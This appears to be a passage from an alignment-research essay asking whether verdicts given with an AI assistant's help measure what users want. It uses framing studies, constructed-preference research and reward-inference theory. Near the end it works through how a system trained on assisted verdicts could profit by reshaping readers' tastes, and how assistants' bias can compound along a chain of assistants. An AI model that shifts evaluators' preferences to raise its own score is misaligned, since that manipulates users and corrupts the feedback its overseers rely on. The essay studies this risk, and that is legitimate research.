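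The results of these tests depend heavily on which conditions count as admissible. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a person multiplies the value of each option by the number of advertisements for it and picks the highest result. If X is worth 3 and Y is worth 2, the person picks X when each has one advertisement, but picks Y by 4 to 3 when Y has two and X has one. If any number of advertisements is admissible, neither option beats the other, although the person plainly values X more. If an assistant could praise a draft without limit, a test would likewise show no preference, so experimenters have to restrict how hard an assistant may push.

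When a reader's verdicts conflict, neither taking the most frequent one nor asking the reader to choose between them clearly resolves the conflict. Bernheim and Rangel object to relying on frequency because an experimenter can invent as many variations of a condition as they like, and because people may judge best in a rare condition. Showing the reader both assistants' reports and asking which verdict they stand by only adds another choice under another condition, and there is no obvious reason to give it more authority than the others. Anyone who doubts the answer could ask for a further choice between those choices, and so on indefinitely.

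### Making the facts equal first

An assistant that reports two open plot lines in draft X gives the reader information about X, so it is not a pure frame. Salant and Rubinstein warn against treating relevant information as a frame. They give the example of a matchmaker who has to find a husband for a particular woman. In their notation, the woman could be the frame, but a sensible matchmaker will rate the men differently for different women.

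Bernheim and Rangel treat what a person has been able to learn about an option as part of that option, so a reader who learns about a draft's open plot lines faces a new choice. To decide whether something belongs to the options or to the conditions under which the person chooses, they suggest imagining that someone else chooses on the person's behalf. If a friend picks a red car for a buyer, the car is still red, but the time at which the buyer would have chosen no longer matters. By this test, the open plot lines belong to the options, and the assistant's tone and emphasis belong to the conditions.

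Bernheim and Rangel would also discard some choices. American visitors to Britain sometimes look left, see no traffic and step in front of a car coming from the right. This doesn't show that they wanted to be hit, because they misperceived their options. The programmer who approved code without seeing the bug made the same kind of mistake. Bernheim and Rangel accept failing a simple knowledge test as grounds for discarding a choice, so experimenters could ask readers how many plot lines each draft leaves open and treat the verdicts of those who answer wrongly as suspect.

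Two assistants given the same sheet of facts may each mention only those that suit their case. Their readers will then know different things, so every reader needs the whole sheet. Readers may also take an AI system's criticism of draft X as evidence that X is worse. Experimenters can deal with this by assigning each assistant a side at random and telling readers that they did so. Some overlap between facts and interpretation will remain. For example, an assistant's claim that a loose end in chapter three spoils the last chapter is partly a fact about the book and partly a way of reading it.

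### The people who do not move

Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires knowing what one person would choose under every condition, but an evaluator usually judges a pair once, with one assistant. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to learn about the people whose choices do not depend on the frame without knowing who they are. Their method rests on four assumptions:

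- *Frame separability*: the frame does not change which option a person prefers.
- *Frame exogeneity*: people who meet one frame do not differ systematically from those who meet the other. Random assignment ensures this.
- *Consistency principle*: anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- *Frame monotonicity*: everyone whom the frame affects moves in the same direction.

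The numbers in the following example are invented. Experimenters assign readers at random to an assistant that criticises draft X or one that criticises draft Y. When the assistant criticises X, 55 per cent choose X. When it criticises Y, 75 per cent choose X and 25 per cent choose Y. If nobody moves against the criticism, a reader who chose X despite hearing it criticised would also have chosen X after hearing Y criticised. So 55 per cent would choose X either way, and by the same reasoning 25 per cent would choose Y either way. Together they make up the 80 per cent who are consistent, and the share of them who prefer X is

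$$\frac{0.55}{0.55 + 0.25} \approx 0.69$$

The other 20 per cent choose whichever draft the assistant did not criticise, so their choices don't show which one they prefer. They might all prefer X or all prefer Y, so the share of all readers who prefer X could be from 55 to 75 per cent. Goldin and Reck add that someone who thinks inconsistent people have no preference worth counting, a view they associate with Fischhoff, can use the 69 per cent figure.

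The assumption that nobody moves against the criticism is doubtful when the critic is an AI system, because some evaluators distrust such systems and may favour whatever they criticise. Suppose 10 per cent of readers choose X when the assistant criticises X, and Y when it criticises Y. The calculation would then overstate firm support for both options. The same percentages would mean that 45 per cent always choose X, 15 per cent always choose Y and 30 per cent follow the criticism. Only 60 per cent would be consistent, and three-quarters of them would prefer X. If 25 per cent move against the criticism, the only consistent readers are the 30 per cent who always choose X. The other 70 per cent could all prefer Y, even though most readers chose X with either assistant.

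Goldin and Reck could not test this assumption directly, but they looked for groups of people whose choices shifted in the opposite direction to the one assumed. Experimenters could look for such groups among evaluators by dividing them according to their attitudes to AI. In Beck and colleagues' study, those attitudes predicted how well participants checked an AI's figures.

People whose choices change with the default may also have different preferences from those whose choices do not. Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large American firm that had switched its pension plan from opt-in to opt-out. Under opt-in, 49 per cent of new employees joined, and under opt-out, 86 per cent did. About 63 per cent were therefore consistent, meaning they would have made the same choice under either policy, and 78 per cent of these preferred to join. The estimate for everyone else depended on why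 they followed the default. If they had the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race, 71 per cent preferred to join. If they followed the default because the decision mattered little to them, 56 per cent did. The second explanation seems to fit evaluators better, since a reader who finds two drafts nearly equal has little reason to disagree with the assistant.

Goldin and Reck propose learning more about such people by changing how easily the frame sways them. In the invented example, experimenters might give some readers an extra hour with the drafts. Suppose 60 per cent of these readers choose X when the assistant criticises X, and 70 per cent when it criticises Y. Then 90 per cent are consistent, up from 80, and the share choosing X even when the assistant criticises it has risen by five points. Half of the newly consistent readers therefore prefer X.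 But this calculation assumes that the hour made readers harder to sway without changing their preferences. Hoeffler and Ariely's work suggests that time spent with the options is part of how preferences form, so using the method here would mean assuming the answer to the question being tested.

The framework itself has the same problem, because it assumes that everyone strictly prefers one of the two options, including people who follow the frame. It therefore cannot identify readers who have no preference. The consistency principle can also fail if both frames carry the same bias. Goldin and Reck's example is an impatient person who takes a smaller sum now, whichever option is the default, and would be better off waiting. Likewise, if both assistants discuss only plot, readers may consistently choose the draft with the better plot because the assistants made plot seem important. Experimenters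 would need assistants that differ in the criteria they use as well as in which draft they criticise, so that one criticises X's plot, for example, and another its prose.

### Asking again later

Experimenters can also measure preferences again after the assistant's influence has had time to fade. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues studied the influence of deciding itself, with no adviser involved, in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008). They asked 28 students to rate features of jobs before showing them two offers. One job had a private office 18 minutes from home but paid 600 dollars below the industry average. The other paid 800 dollars above it and had better holidays, but came with a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. After choosing, the students rated the good features of their chosen job as more desirable than before and its bad features as less undesirable. Their ratings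 for the rejected job shifted the opposite way. A week later, their ratings were not significantly different from the original ones.

In a second experiment, 82 students made two such choices and rated the features again after 10 to 15 minutes. In three of the four groups, the ratings had already returned to their starting level. The exception was the group that chose the better-paid job with the cubicle, and the researchers had no clear explanation.

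The evidence is weaker for how much weight the students gave each feature, which is what an assistant's remarks are most likely to change. Before the choice, the features that would favour the chosen job and those that would count against it had the same average weight, 5.7 out of 8. Straight after the choice, they were 1.3 points apart. A week later the gap was 0.4, but the weight of the unfavourable features had recovered only slightly, from 4.6 to 4.8. The shifts also strengthened preferences that the students already had. Simon and colleagues did not observe reversals, such as an assistant would cause if it turned a reader from X to Y.

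If a reader switches from X to Y with the assistant's help and returns to X a month later, the help probably did not uncover a lasting preference for Y. But the reader may have returned to X only because they forgot what they learned. If they forgot a real hole in X's plot that the assistant had pointed out, their later verdict would be less informed than their earlier one. Experimenters can reduce this problem by showing the sheet of facts again, without any argument, before the last verdict.

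A lasting change is no easier to interpret, because Simonson's liking for the pillow would presumably have lasted, and so might a preference that the assistant created. In the experiments in *When Flexibility Is Stable*, people chose between odours and afterwards rated the ones they had chosen as more pleasant than before, even a week later. The change also lasted in an experiment where they chose before smelling anything, so their choices could not have reflected how much they liked the smells. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped photograph carried the new preference into later choices, and others in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote.

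Studies disagree on how long induced preference changes last. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* found no effect on ratings of faces after two weeks, though it cites a study by Sharot and colleagues in which changes lasted more than two years. Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when the features are new to a person or when the person keeps returning to the decision. *Contracts with Framing* (Salant and Siegel, 2018) argues that a seller's frame probably has a temporary effect, because buyers meet it only at the point of sale and rare or irrelevant influences fade faster. A paid evaluator reads the same assistant's comments on every pair, so a few weeks away may not be enough for the influence to fade.

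### A full design

Two recent studies of AI debate already use part of the needed design, on questions with right answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, question either two AI systems arguing for opposite answers or a single system arguing for an assigned answer, and then judge the claims again. With two systems, accuracy rose from 63 to 70 per cent. The single system changed people's minds 75 per cent of the time when it argued for the truth against a wrong initial answer, and 51 per cent of the time when it argued for a falsehood against a right one.

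Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern on little-known scientific topics. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, while it was about 50 per cent with a single adviser. They also tested whether reading a debate helped people answer a related question it had not covered. Accuracy rose from 51 to 58 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

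Both teams could recognise a good change of mind because they knew the answers. With a matter of taste, experimenters can learn more by showing the two opposed assistants to different people, since someone who hears both and settles on X may only have followed the better speaker. Stories would suit the purpose. Each reader asks for a story, and an AI system writes two openings of about ten pages, short enough to read in full. The experiment would then run as follows:

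1. Readers finish both openings and record which they prefer and how strongly.
2. Experimenters assign them at random to four groups. Two groups receive the same sheet of facts about both openings and an assistant, which criticises X in one group and Y in the other. Another group receives only the facts, and the last receives nothing.
3. Everyone answers factual questions about the openings and gives a second verdict.
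4. Several weeks later, everyone rereads the openings, with the same fact sheet if they had one before, and gives a third verdict without an assistant. They also judge some new pairs.
5. Experimenters pick one of the reader's three verdicts at random and send the rest of that story.

The last step gives readers a reason to choose for themselves instead of copying the assistant. The group without help is necessary because verdicts change on their own. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains a related problem identified by Chen and Risen. If people rate two things, choose between them and rate them again, the chosen one can appear to have gained value even though nobody's preferences have changed, because the choice carries information that the first, imprecise rating missed. Chen and Risen therefore added a group that rated everything twice before choosing.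 In the story experiment, some readers should also skip the first verdict, because giving it may commit them to an answer. Distinguishing a ten-point gap between two groups from chance would take nearly 400 readers in each, many more than Simon and colleagues had.

In this invented example, 60 per cent of every group choose X at first. The table shows the share who choose X later. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for readers whose assistant criticised X and the second is for those whose assistant criticised Y.

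| Straight after help | Weeks later | Facts only, both times | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 | 60 | Readers had settled dispositions before any help |
| 80 and 80 | 80 and 80 | 80 | The facts brought out existing dispositions |
| 50 and 75 | 60 and 60 | 60 | The assistant had a temporary influence |
| 50 and 75 | 50 and 75 | 60 | The assistant created lasting preferences |

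Group totals can hide readers switching in opposite directions, and if many did, the results in the first row would be weak evidence. Experimenters could check by comparing each reader's first and second verdicts, then comparing how often readers switched with and without help. If readers without help changed sides almost half the time, most of them probably had no preference for an assistant to reveal or replace.

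Interpreting the second row depends largely on the facts-only group. If both assistants moved their readers to 80 per cent while the facts alone left readers at 60, both assistants would have had a similar influence beyond the facts, perhaps through a criterion that both treated as obvious. The new pairs help to interpret the last row. If an assistant criticised X for its plot and its readers now favour tidier plots in stories the assistant never discussed, they have adopted a general standard. If they have only come to like Y, they may be standing by their earlier choice.

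Even the clearest results could not show that a preference existed before anyone asked, because the first verdict is already an answer to a question. Each group's figures would be the same whether readers had a dormant liking for tidy plots or a habit of mind that led nearly all of them to form that liking as soon as they compared two stories. The last row could also combine readers who discovered what they had always liked with readers who acquired a new taste, as the beer drinker did. The experiment can estimate how many readers an assistant influenced, but it cannot identify with certainty which ones would have chosen differently with the other assistant, because no reader can meet both for the first time.

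## The argument that assisted feedback does not measure user intent

Developers who knew how many readers an assistant had influenced would still have to decide whether those readers' verdicts measure what they wanted. The case that they do not has four premises:

1. User intent exists before the evaluation.
2. Feedback measures user intent only if the verdict depends on that intent and not on the manner of asking.
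3. Assistance changes verdicts in ways that corrected facts do not explain.
4. A verdict changed in this way is not the user's own.

Suppose a reader asks for a fantasy novel and at first prefers draft A. An assistant then talks at length about plot, without telling the reader anything new about either draft, and the reader switches to B. The reader's intent existed when they made the request, but the assistant's choice of subject changed the verdict, so the verdict depends on how the reader is asked. Even if the reader now wants a tidy plot and the verdict correctly reports that wish, it does not measure the intent behind the request.

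The conclusion that assisted feedback does not measure user intent could mean that no assisted verdict measures intent, or only that some do not. The premises support only the weaker claim, because they do not imply that assistance always changes verdicts in this way. The programmer who rejected code after an assistant pointed out a bug is a counterexample to the stronger claim, because the programmer had wanted working code from the start and the assistant supplied only a fact.

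The argument is also specifically about assisted feedback, so it has to assume that users have an intent before they judge. If users have no intent on some point until they judge, an unassisted verdict on that point doesn't measure their intent either, so the complaint applies to all feedback.

### Whether intent comes first

We can think of a user's intent as the set of outputs that would satisfy it. A request for a fantasy novel, for example, rules out a cookery book and a ten-page story but leaves open how many plot lines the ending should resolve. If only draft B is in the set, the verdict "B is better than A" can reflect the intent. If both drafts are in the set, the intent doesn't rank them, and the verdict may reflect a dormant preference or add something to what the user wanted.

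When users make a request, they usually have a general intent but often haven't decided the details. As models improve, more comparisons will be between two outputs that both do what the user asked, and fewer verdicts will reflect an intent the user had when making the request.

One way to defend the premise is to define intent as what the user would want after reflection. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell take human values to be roughly whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". Their target is the answer a person would give with help avoiding their biases, all the knowledge in the world, and unlimited time to think. On this definition, the reader's question about the two drafts already has an answer, just as a long division has an answer before anyone works it out.

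Unlike long division, which gives the same answer whichever method one uses, years of reflection might lead a reader to different conclusions depending on which books they reread first. Irving and Askell themselves say it is unclear whether the idea is well defined for actual people. They would call an AI system aligned if it recognises where people remain uncertain or disagree and acts in a way that works however the uncertainty is resolved. They add that doing nothing is usually a safe fallback. That is sensible advice for a potentially catastrophic decision, but it provides no label for training a reward model on the two drafts.

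Economists have debated a similar idea under the name preference purification. When a person's choices contradict one another, the analyst treats some of them as mistakes and tries to work out what the person would have chosen without making those mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a human being as a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In one experiment they discuss, students who had been given a coffee mug asked a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether the first price is too high or the second too low.

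Their main argument is a thought experiment about a man called Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. They compare Joe with SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If his reasoning doesn't determine how to weigh health against pleasure, he makes no mistake by taking whichever is more prominent. Removing all of Joe's errors would then not reveal a preference between cake and fruit. Similarly, a reader who knew everything about both novels might still have no basis for weighing plot against the narrator's voice.

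Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are simpler. Households often fail to choose the cheapest of several tariffs for identical energy. Calling this a mistake is reasonable because it is safe to assume that people would rather pay less for the same thing. The programmer who missed the bug is in much the same position.

They also discuss the statistician Leonard Savage, who corrected his preferences. He preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violated the theory of rational choice that he was defending. Savage then redescribed all four gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets. Within each pair, the prizes differed only on tickets 1 to 11, so he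 asked whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He would not, so he reversed his second preference and felt that he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that Savage's reflection led him to the one correct answer. He could also have become consistent by reversing his first preference. His new description of the gambles gave him no information he could not have worked out from the old one. An assistant that redescribes two drafts may influence a reader in the same way.

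*The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that preference purification can do without an inner rational agent. It relies instead on structural rationality, which requires a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences to fit together, regardless of how the person formed them. A person's purified preferences are then those of the consistent version of the person closest to the real one. If Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires choosing fruit, the nearest consistent Joe chooses fruit. This works for Joe because one of his intentions bears on the choice, but it doesn't help with Savage, who could have become consistent by changing either preference.

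### What verdicts alone can show

Even if a reader did have an intent beforehand, nobody could work it out from the reader's verdicts alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result of this kind. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour:

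$$\pi = p(R)$$

For any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner produces $\pi$ from $R$, because we can always choose one that produces $\pi$ whatever the person wants. So a reader who keeps picking tidy plots may like them and choose sensibly, or may hate them and choose against their own wishes every time.

More observations would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. An experiment that gave readers opposed assistants would therefore leave the same range of explanations open.

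Scientists often choose between explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, some absurd explanations of a person's behavior are close to the simplest possible. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment. Any explanation can also be reversed, so that the person has the opposite preferences and consistently acts against them. The reversed version is about as simple as the original because it only changes two signs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that the explanation most of us would accept is more complex than these because it has to specify the strength of each bias.

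To choose between the explanations, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, has a strong hand and decides to call. She may want to win money and be relying on her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. The two goals are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call. We could learn more by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she then acts sensibly on that knowledge.

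Verdicts alone cannot prove either the developers' claim that an assistant helped a reader express an earlier intent or the critics' claim that it led the reader away from one. Both sides have to assume something about what readers want. Almost everyone would accept the assumption that programmers want code that runs, but there is no equally safe assumption about whether a particular reader wanted plot to count for more than prose.

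### How much disturbance a measurement can survive

Taken literally, the requirement that a verdict not depend on how the question is asked would rule out all feedback. Even without an assistant, people can favour one option when choosing and another when setting prices. In a study by Irwin and colleagues that Slovic describes, 41 per cent of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *On the Econ within* that neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the neutral method.

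Physical instruments also disturb what they measure. Suppose a thermometer at 20 degrees goes into a cup of water at 80 degrees, and warming the thermometer by one degree takes a hundredth of the heat needed to warm the water by one degree. The thermometer will read 79.4 degrees. For most purposes the error is too small to matter, and someone who needs more precision can work out the original temperature because the size of the disturbance is known. If the cup held only a few drops of water, which took the same heat to warm as the thermometer, the reading would be 50 degrees.

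Assisted verdicts can also rank drafts correctly when the assistant has some influence on evaluators. Suppose an assistant's comments can change the difference between two drafts' scores by at most one point in a Bradley-Terry model. If 85 per cent of evaluators choose B, its lead in the model is 1.73 points. B's real lead is then between 0.73 and 2.73 points, so B is ahead even if the assistant had the largest possible effect. If only 60 per cent choose B, the lead is 0.41 points, and the real difference could favour either draft. Under this limit, developers could trust the order of the drafts whenever more than 73 per cent of evaluators agreed.

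A better version of the premise is therefore that a verdict measures intent only if no acceptable way of asking would have reversed it. Many assisted verdicts would meet this condition. But developers rarely know how much an assistant can sway people, so they can't correct for its influence or be sure that it stays within a limit.

An error in assisted scores that is tolerable for ranking two drafts can be too large when the scores are used to train a model. Suppose the assistant's comments add 0.1 points to a draft's score for each plot line it resolves. If two drafts differ by three resolved plot lines, this shifts the gap between their scores by only 0.3 points, which seldom changes the winner. But if a model trained to maximize the score learns to resolve 20 more plot lines than readers care about, it gains two points from the assistant's influence alone.

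To measure intent, a verdict must also vary with what the user wants. Suppose an assistant persuades everyone to choose B, and all of them would have preferred B without it. Every verdict is correct, but none measures intent, because the assistant would also have persuaded people who wanted something else.

### Changes that corrected facts do not explain

Irving and Askell describe an invented debate that shows how facts and preferences mix in an assistant's arguments. Two AI systems advise a person on where to go on holiday, and one recommends Alaska while the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Anyone can check both statements. In another version, the first system says Bali is far too hot, and the second answers, "You prefer too hot to too cold."

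That answer is a claim about the judge. A judge who accepts it may be remembering something true about themselves, or may never have compared Bali and Alaska and be agreeing because the claim sounds plausible. Facts about the two places can't show which is the case, so if the judge then chooses Bali, corrected facts don't fully explain the choice.

The experiments support the premise that assistance sometimes changes verdicts in this way. People adopted an assistant's wrong answers to factual questions, which can't be explained by the assistant correcting their facts. In the delivery game, the measure shown on the screen changed people's choices even though their goal stayed the same. The evidence that assistance changes what people want is much weaker. The largest shift in verdicts, from AI-suggested labels, may have resulted from teaching, and the clearest case of an assistant introducing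 a new standard involved three raters and one pair of replies.

The premise also leaves out some legitimate help. An assistant may teach an evaluator how to do the task, or remind a reader of something they care about but had forgotten. Such help doesn't correct a fact about the output, but the verdict can still reflect what the user wants. Critics should count only the changes in verdict that remain after allowing for this help, and no experiment has yet measured how many there are.

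In some of the remaining changes, the user defers to the AI, and in others the user forms a new preference with its help. The first case clearly supports the premise that the verdict is not the user's own, since the user may not agree with it. The second case is harder to judge, because the user does agree with the verdict.

### Whose verdict it is

People form many of their tastes with other people's help. If a friend explains what to listen for in a piece of music and the listener comes to love it, few of us would say that the love belongs to the friend. So an assistant's help in forming a preference does not by itself make the user's verdict someone else's, and critics need a reason to treat some kinds of influence differently from others.

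Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic compared survey designers to architects rather than archaeologists "carefully uncovering what is there". They recommended dividing a complex value into parts, asking about each part, and combining the answers systematically. The result is defensible because anyone can inspect the steps. Slovic cites Delquié's similar view that people should look for truth in the process rather than the outcome.

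If this is correct, a constructed verdict can be the user's own when it is constructed openly and carefully. An assistant comes close to this standard if it shows the reader several ways to weigh plot against prose and how each changes the result, but not if it talks only about plot. However, the assistant may come from the company whose model the reader is judging, and that company may prefer an evaluation in which its model does well.

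MacLean argues that doctors help to construct their patients' preferences. This is a problem for shared decision making, in which the doctor supplies expert information and the patient, who knows what matters to them, takes the main responsibility. The usual justification for this arrangement fails if the doctor's information helps to create the values that the patient was supposed to bring. The doctor's job then becomes harder and riskier. MacLean wants a more involved and interactive process but gives no simple rules for how doctors can avoid dominating their patients.

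One test for domination is whether a different patient would have reached a different decision after the same conversation. If a patient who fears surgery and a patient who fears long-term medication both leave wanting surgery, the doctor has probably dominated at least one of them. If they leave wanting different treatments, each decision still depends on the patient, even though both had help making it. The test does not require the patient to have had a preference before the conversation, only that something about the patient affects the decision. Developers could apply it to assistants by checking whether evaluators with different stated tastes still give different verdicts after reading the same comments.

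Trials have tested whether help with decisions brings people closer to their own values. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or online tools that explain the options for treatment or screening, give evidence on benefits and harms, and help patients clarify what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. Most trials compared an aid with usual care.

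| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice matches the patient's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | Moderate |
| Accurate view of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | High |
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 12 points higher | 107 | High |
| Patient leaves the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 | High |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 | High |

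These results count against the view that a judgment is the user's own only if they made it without help. Patients given a decision aid knew more, were less likely to leave the decision to the clinician, and more often chose options that matched their values. The gains in knowledge suggest that much of the help came from correcting factual mistakes.

The result about values is harder to interpret because the aid can influence both the values patients report and the choices they make. According to *Embedding a Choice Experiment in an Online Decision Aid or Tool*, international standards treat an exercise for clarifying values as an important part of an aid. In these exercises, patients work out how much each feature of a treatment matters to them. If the exercise leads a patient to rate independence above a longer life, and the patient chooses accordingly, the choice will match those values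 whether the exercise uncovered them or helped to create them.

Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, found that a values clarification exercise made people's choices match their values more closely without making them feel clearer about those values. This fits the suspicion that such exercises can make people more consistent without helping them know themselves better. But people might also act more in line with their values without feeling any clearer about them.

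Regret doesn't depend on the exercise, and the trials found no difference in it between patients with and without an aid. If many patients without an aid had chosen against their real values, they might later have regretted it more. But people tend to come to like what they have chosen, so regret is an imprecise measure of whether a choice matched their values. The trials are therefore good evidence that balanced help leaves patients better informed, but weaker evidence that it reveals values they already had. They also provide little evidence about assistants that suggest a label, since an aid that sets out several options does not recommend one.

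Armstrong and Mindermann formally distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence. By their definition, an AI system overrides a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their own behaviour serves that function badly. A manipulative advertisement does this by leading people to buy what they don't want, whereas an informative one helps them get what they want. Applying the definition requires knowing the reward function, which cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. The definition also has no neutral starting point, because a system that could help someone choose better but does nothing counts as overriding them too. It therefore treats withholding a helpful assistant from the programmer the same way as giving the reader a biased one.

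They also show why a system trained to satisfy people might change their wants. Suppose the system thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that wants it has created count as the person's real ones. If it leaves the reader alone, it can earn 10 points by satisfying their present taste. If it gives the reader a new taste that is very easy to satisfy, it can earn 20 points by the new standard while its novels are still worth 9 by the old one. Its expected score is then

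$$0.1 \times 20 + 0.9 \times 9 = 10.1$$

which is slightly better than leaving the reader alone. The system needs no intention to manipulate anyone. It only has to give some weight to the possibility that a verdict it has shaped is as good as any other, and training on assisted verdicts without distinguishing among them gives that possibility full weight.

### An assistant that the user trained

Supporters of recursive reward modeling also reply that the user trained the first assistant, so its comments apply the user's own standards to harder cases, much as someone who has used the same personal shopper for years can accept a suggested coat as reflecting their own taste.

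The reply has some force, but it is weaker in practice than in theory. Developers usually train assistants on verdicts from many paid evaluators, so the standards a particular reader encounters come mostly from other people. Even an assistant trained by one reader may have learned only to summarise plots and find spelling mistakes. Its skill at those tasks doesn't show how much that reader thinks plot should count.

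Critics can also point out that verdicts given with one assistant train the next. Let $g_k$ be how much more weight assistant $A_k$ gives to plot than the reader does. With the assistant's help, the reader's verdicts move a share $\alpha$ of the way towards its weighting. The next assistant learns from those verdicts and adds a small lean of its own, $\delta$, perhaps because a loose plot line is easier to describe than a dull voice. Then

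$$g_{k+1} = \alpha\, g_k + \delta, \qquad \text{which approaches } \frac{\delta}{1-\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.3 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the gap settles at about 0.14, so the reader's judgement keeps the chain close to what they want. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, the gap rises towards 1. If the reader accepts everything the assistant suggests, $\alpha$ is 1 and the gap grows by 0.1 with each new assistant. Leike and colleagues expected the user's share of the evaluation to shrink as the chain gets longer, which would push $\alpha$ upwards.

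This calculation assumes that the reader's taste stays the same. Suppose instead that the reader adopts the weighting behind their latest verdicts, as people did when they treated an arbitrary first price as a precedent. The reader's taste then keeps moving towards plot, by $\alpha\delta$, or 0.03, with each assistant. The gap between the reader and the current assistant is always 0.1, so a developer who compared only those two would find them in close agreement at every stage. The developer would need a record of what the reader preferred at the beginning to detect the movement.

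The reply is therefore strongest when the reader has a firm standard and still does much of the judging, which is also when the reader least needs the argument that the assistant represents their judgment.

### Giving up the claim to measure intent

Developers could respond by claiming less. Infante and colleagues suggest that economists who tidy up inconsistent choices should describe this as regularisation, or fitting untidy data into a simple model that is useful for some purpose. They compare this to a model of unemployment that gives every job seeker one home address. Some people have two homes and some have none, so the economist assigns addresses more or less arbitrarily, without claiming to have discovered where anyone really lives.

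A reward model could have the same status. Developers would say that it summarises verdicts well enough to train a helpful system, and drop the claim that it measures what users wanted. They would then need other evidence that the system serves users, such as whether readers finish the novels and ask for more. But by the time developers have this evidence, the system itself may also have influenced the readers.

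Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose changing the target instead. They argue that people's preferences have several layers, from passing urges to lasting values, that they change over time, and that people partly construct them through dealings with technology. If so, an AI system that aims at a person's present preferences is helping to produce the signal it is trained to follow. Kanwal and Tran would have developers govern how a system influences preferences over time. The system would pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five limits:

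- *Inner coherence*: it should not set a person's short-term wants against their deeper commitments.
- *Reflective endorsement*: the person should approve, at the end, of how things went.
- *Bounded influence*: it should not change the person's preferences too much or too fast.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it should not add to the factual errors behind those preferences.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

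The limit on influence shows how the proposal would work. If $\theta_t$ stands for the person's preferences at time *t*, $\pi$ for how the system behaves and $\pi_0$ for some baseline behaviour, then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

Here *d* measures the distance between the preferences people would be expected to have under the two kinds of behaviour, and *B* is the total influence allowed. Another limit caps the distance at each step. An assistant could then help a reader develop a taste for tidy plots, but the limits would restrict how much and how quickly it could do so.

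The proposal fits the evidence on constructed preferences better than the assumption that intent is fixed, and it allows help that changes people for the better. Its weakest part is the test of later approval. Suppose one assistant leads a reader to love tidy plots, and another would have led the same reader to love open endings. At the end of the year, the reader would approve of whichever assistant they had, so both would pass and the test could not show which one served the reader.

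Infante and colleagues raise the same difficulty in their reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who argued that Joe's regret about eating sweet things shows that he really prefers fruit. They imagine Joe looking in a mirror, worrying about his waistline and regretting the cake. But if he had been unable to buy cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Standing at the mirror also affects Joe's judgement, just as looking back at the end of the year affects a reader's.

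The limit on influence reduces this problem but does not solve it, because it restricts how far an assistant can move someone but not the direction. The limit also depends on the baseline, for which Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, and that their framework needs further value judgements about which changes count as improvements.

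A further objection is that the proposal brings back the measurement problem it was meant to avoid. Preferences are hidden, so the system now has to infer them from behaviour, feedback and language at every moment. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe applies to each inference.

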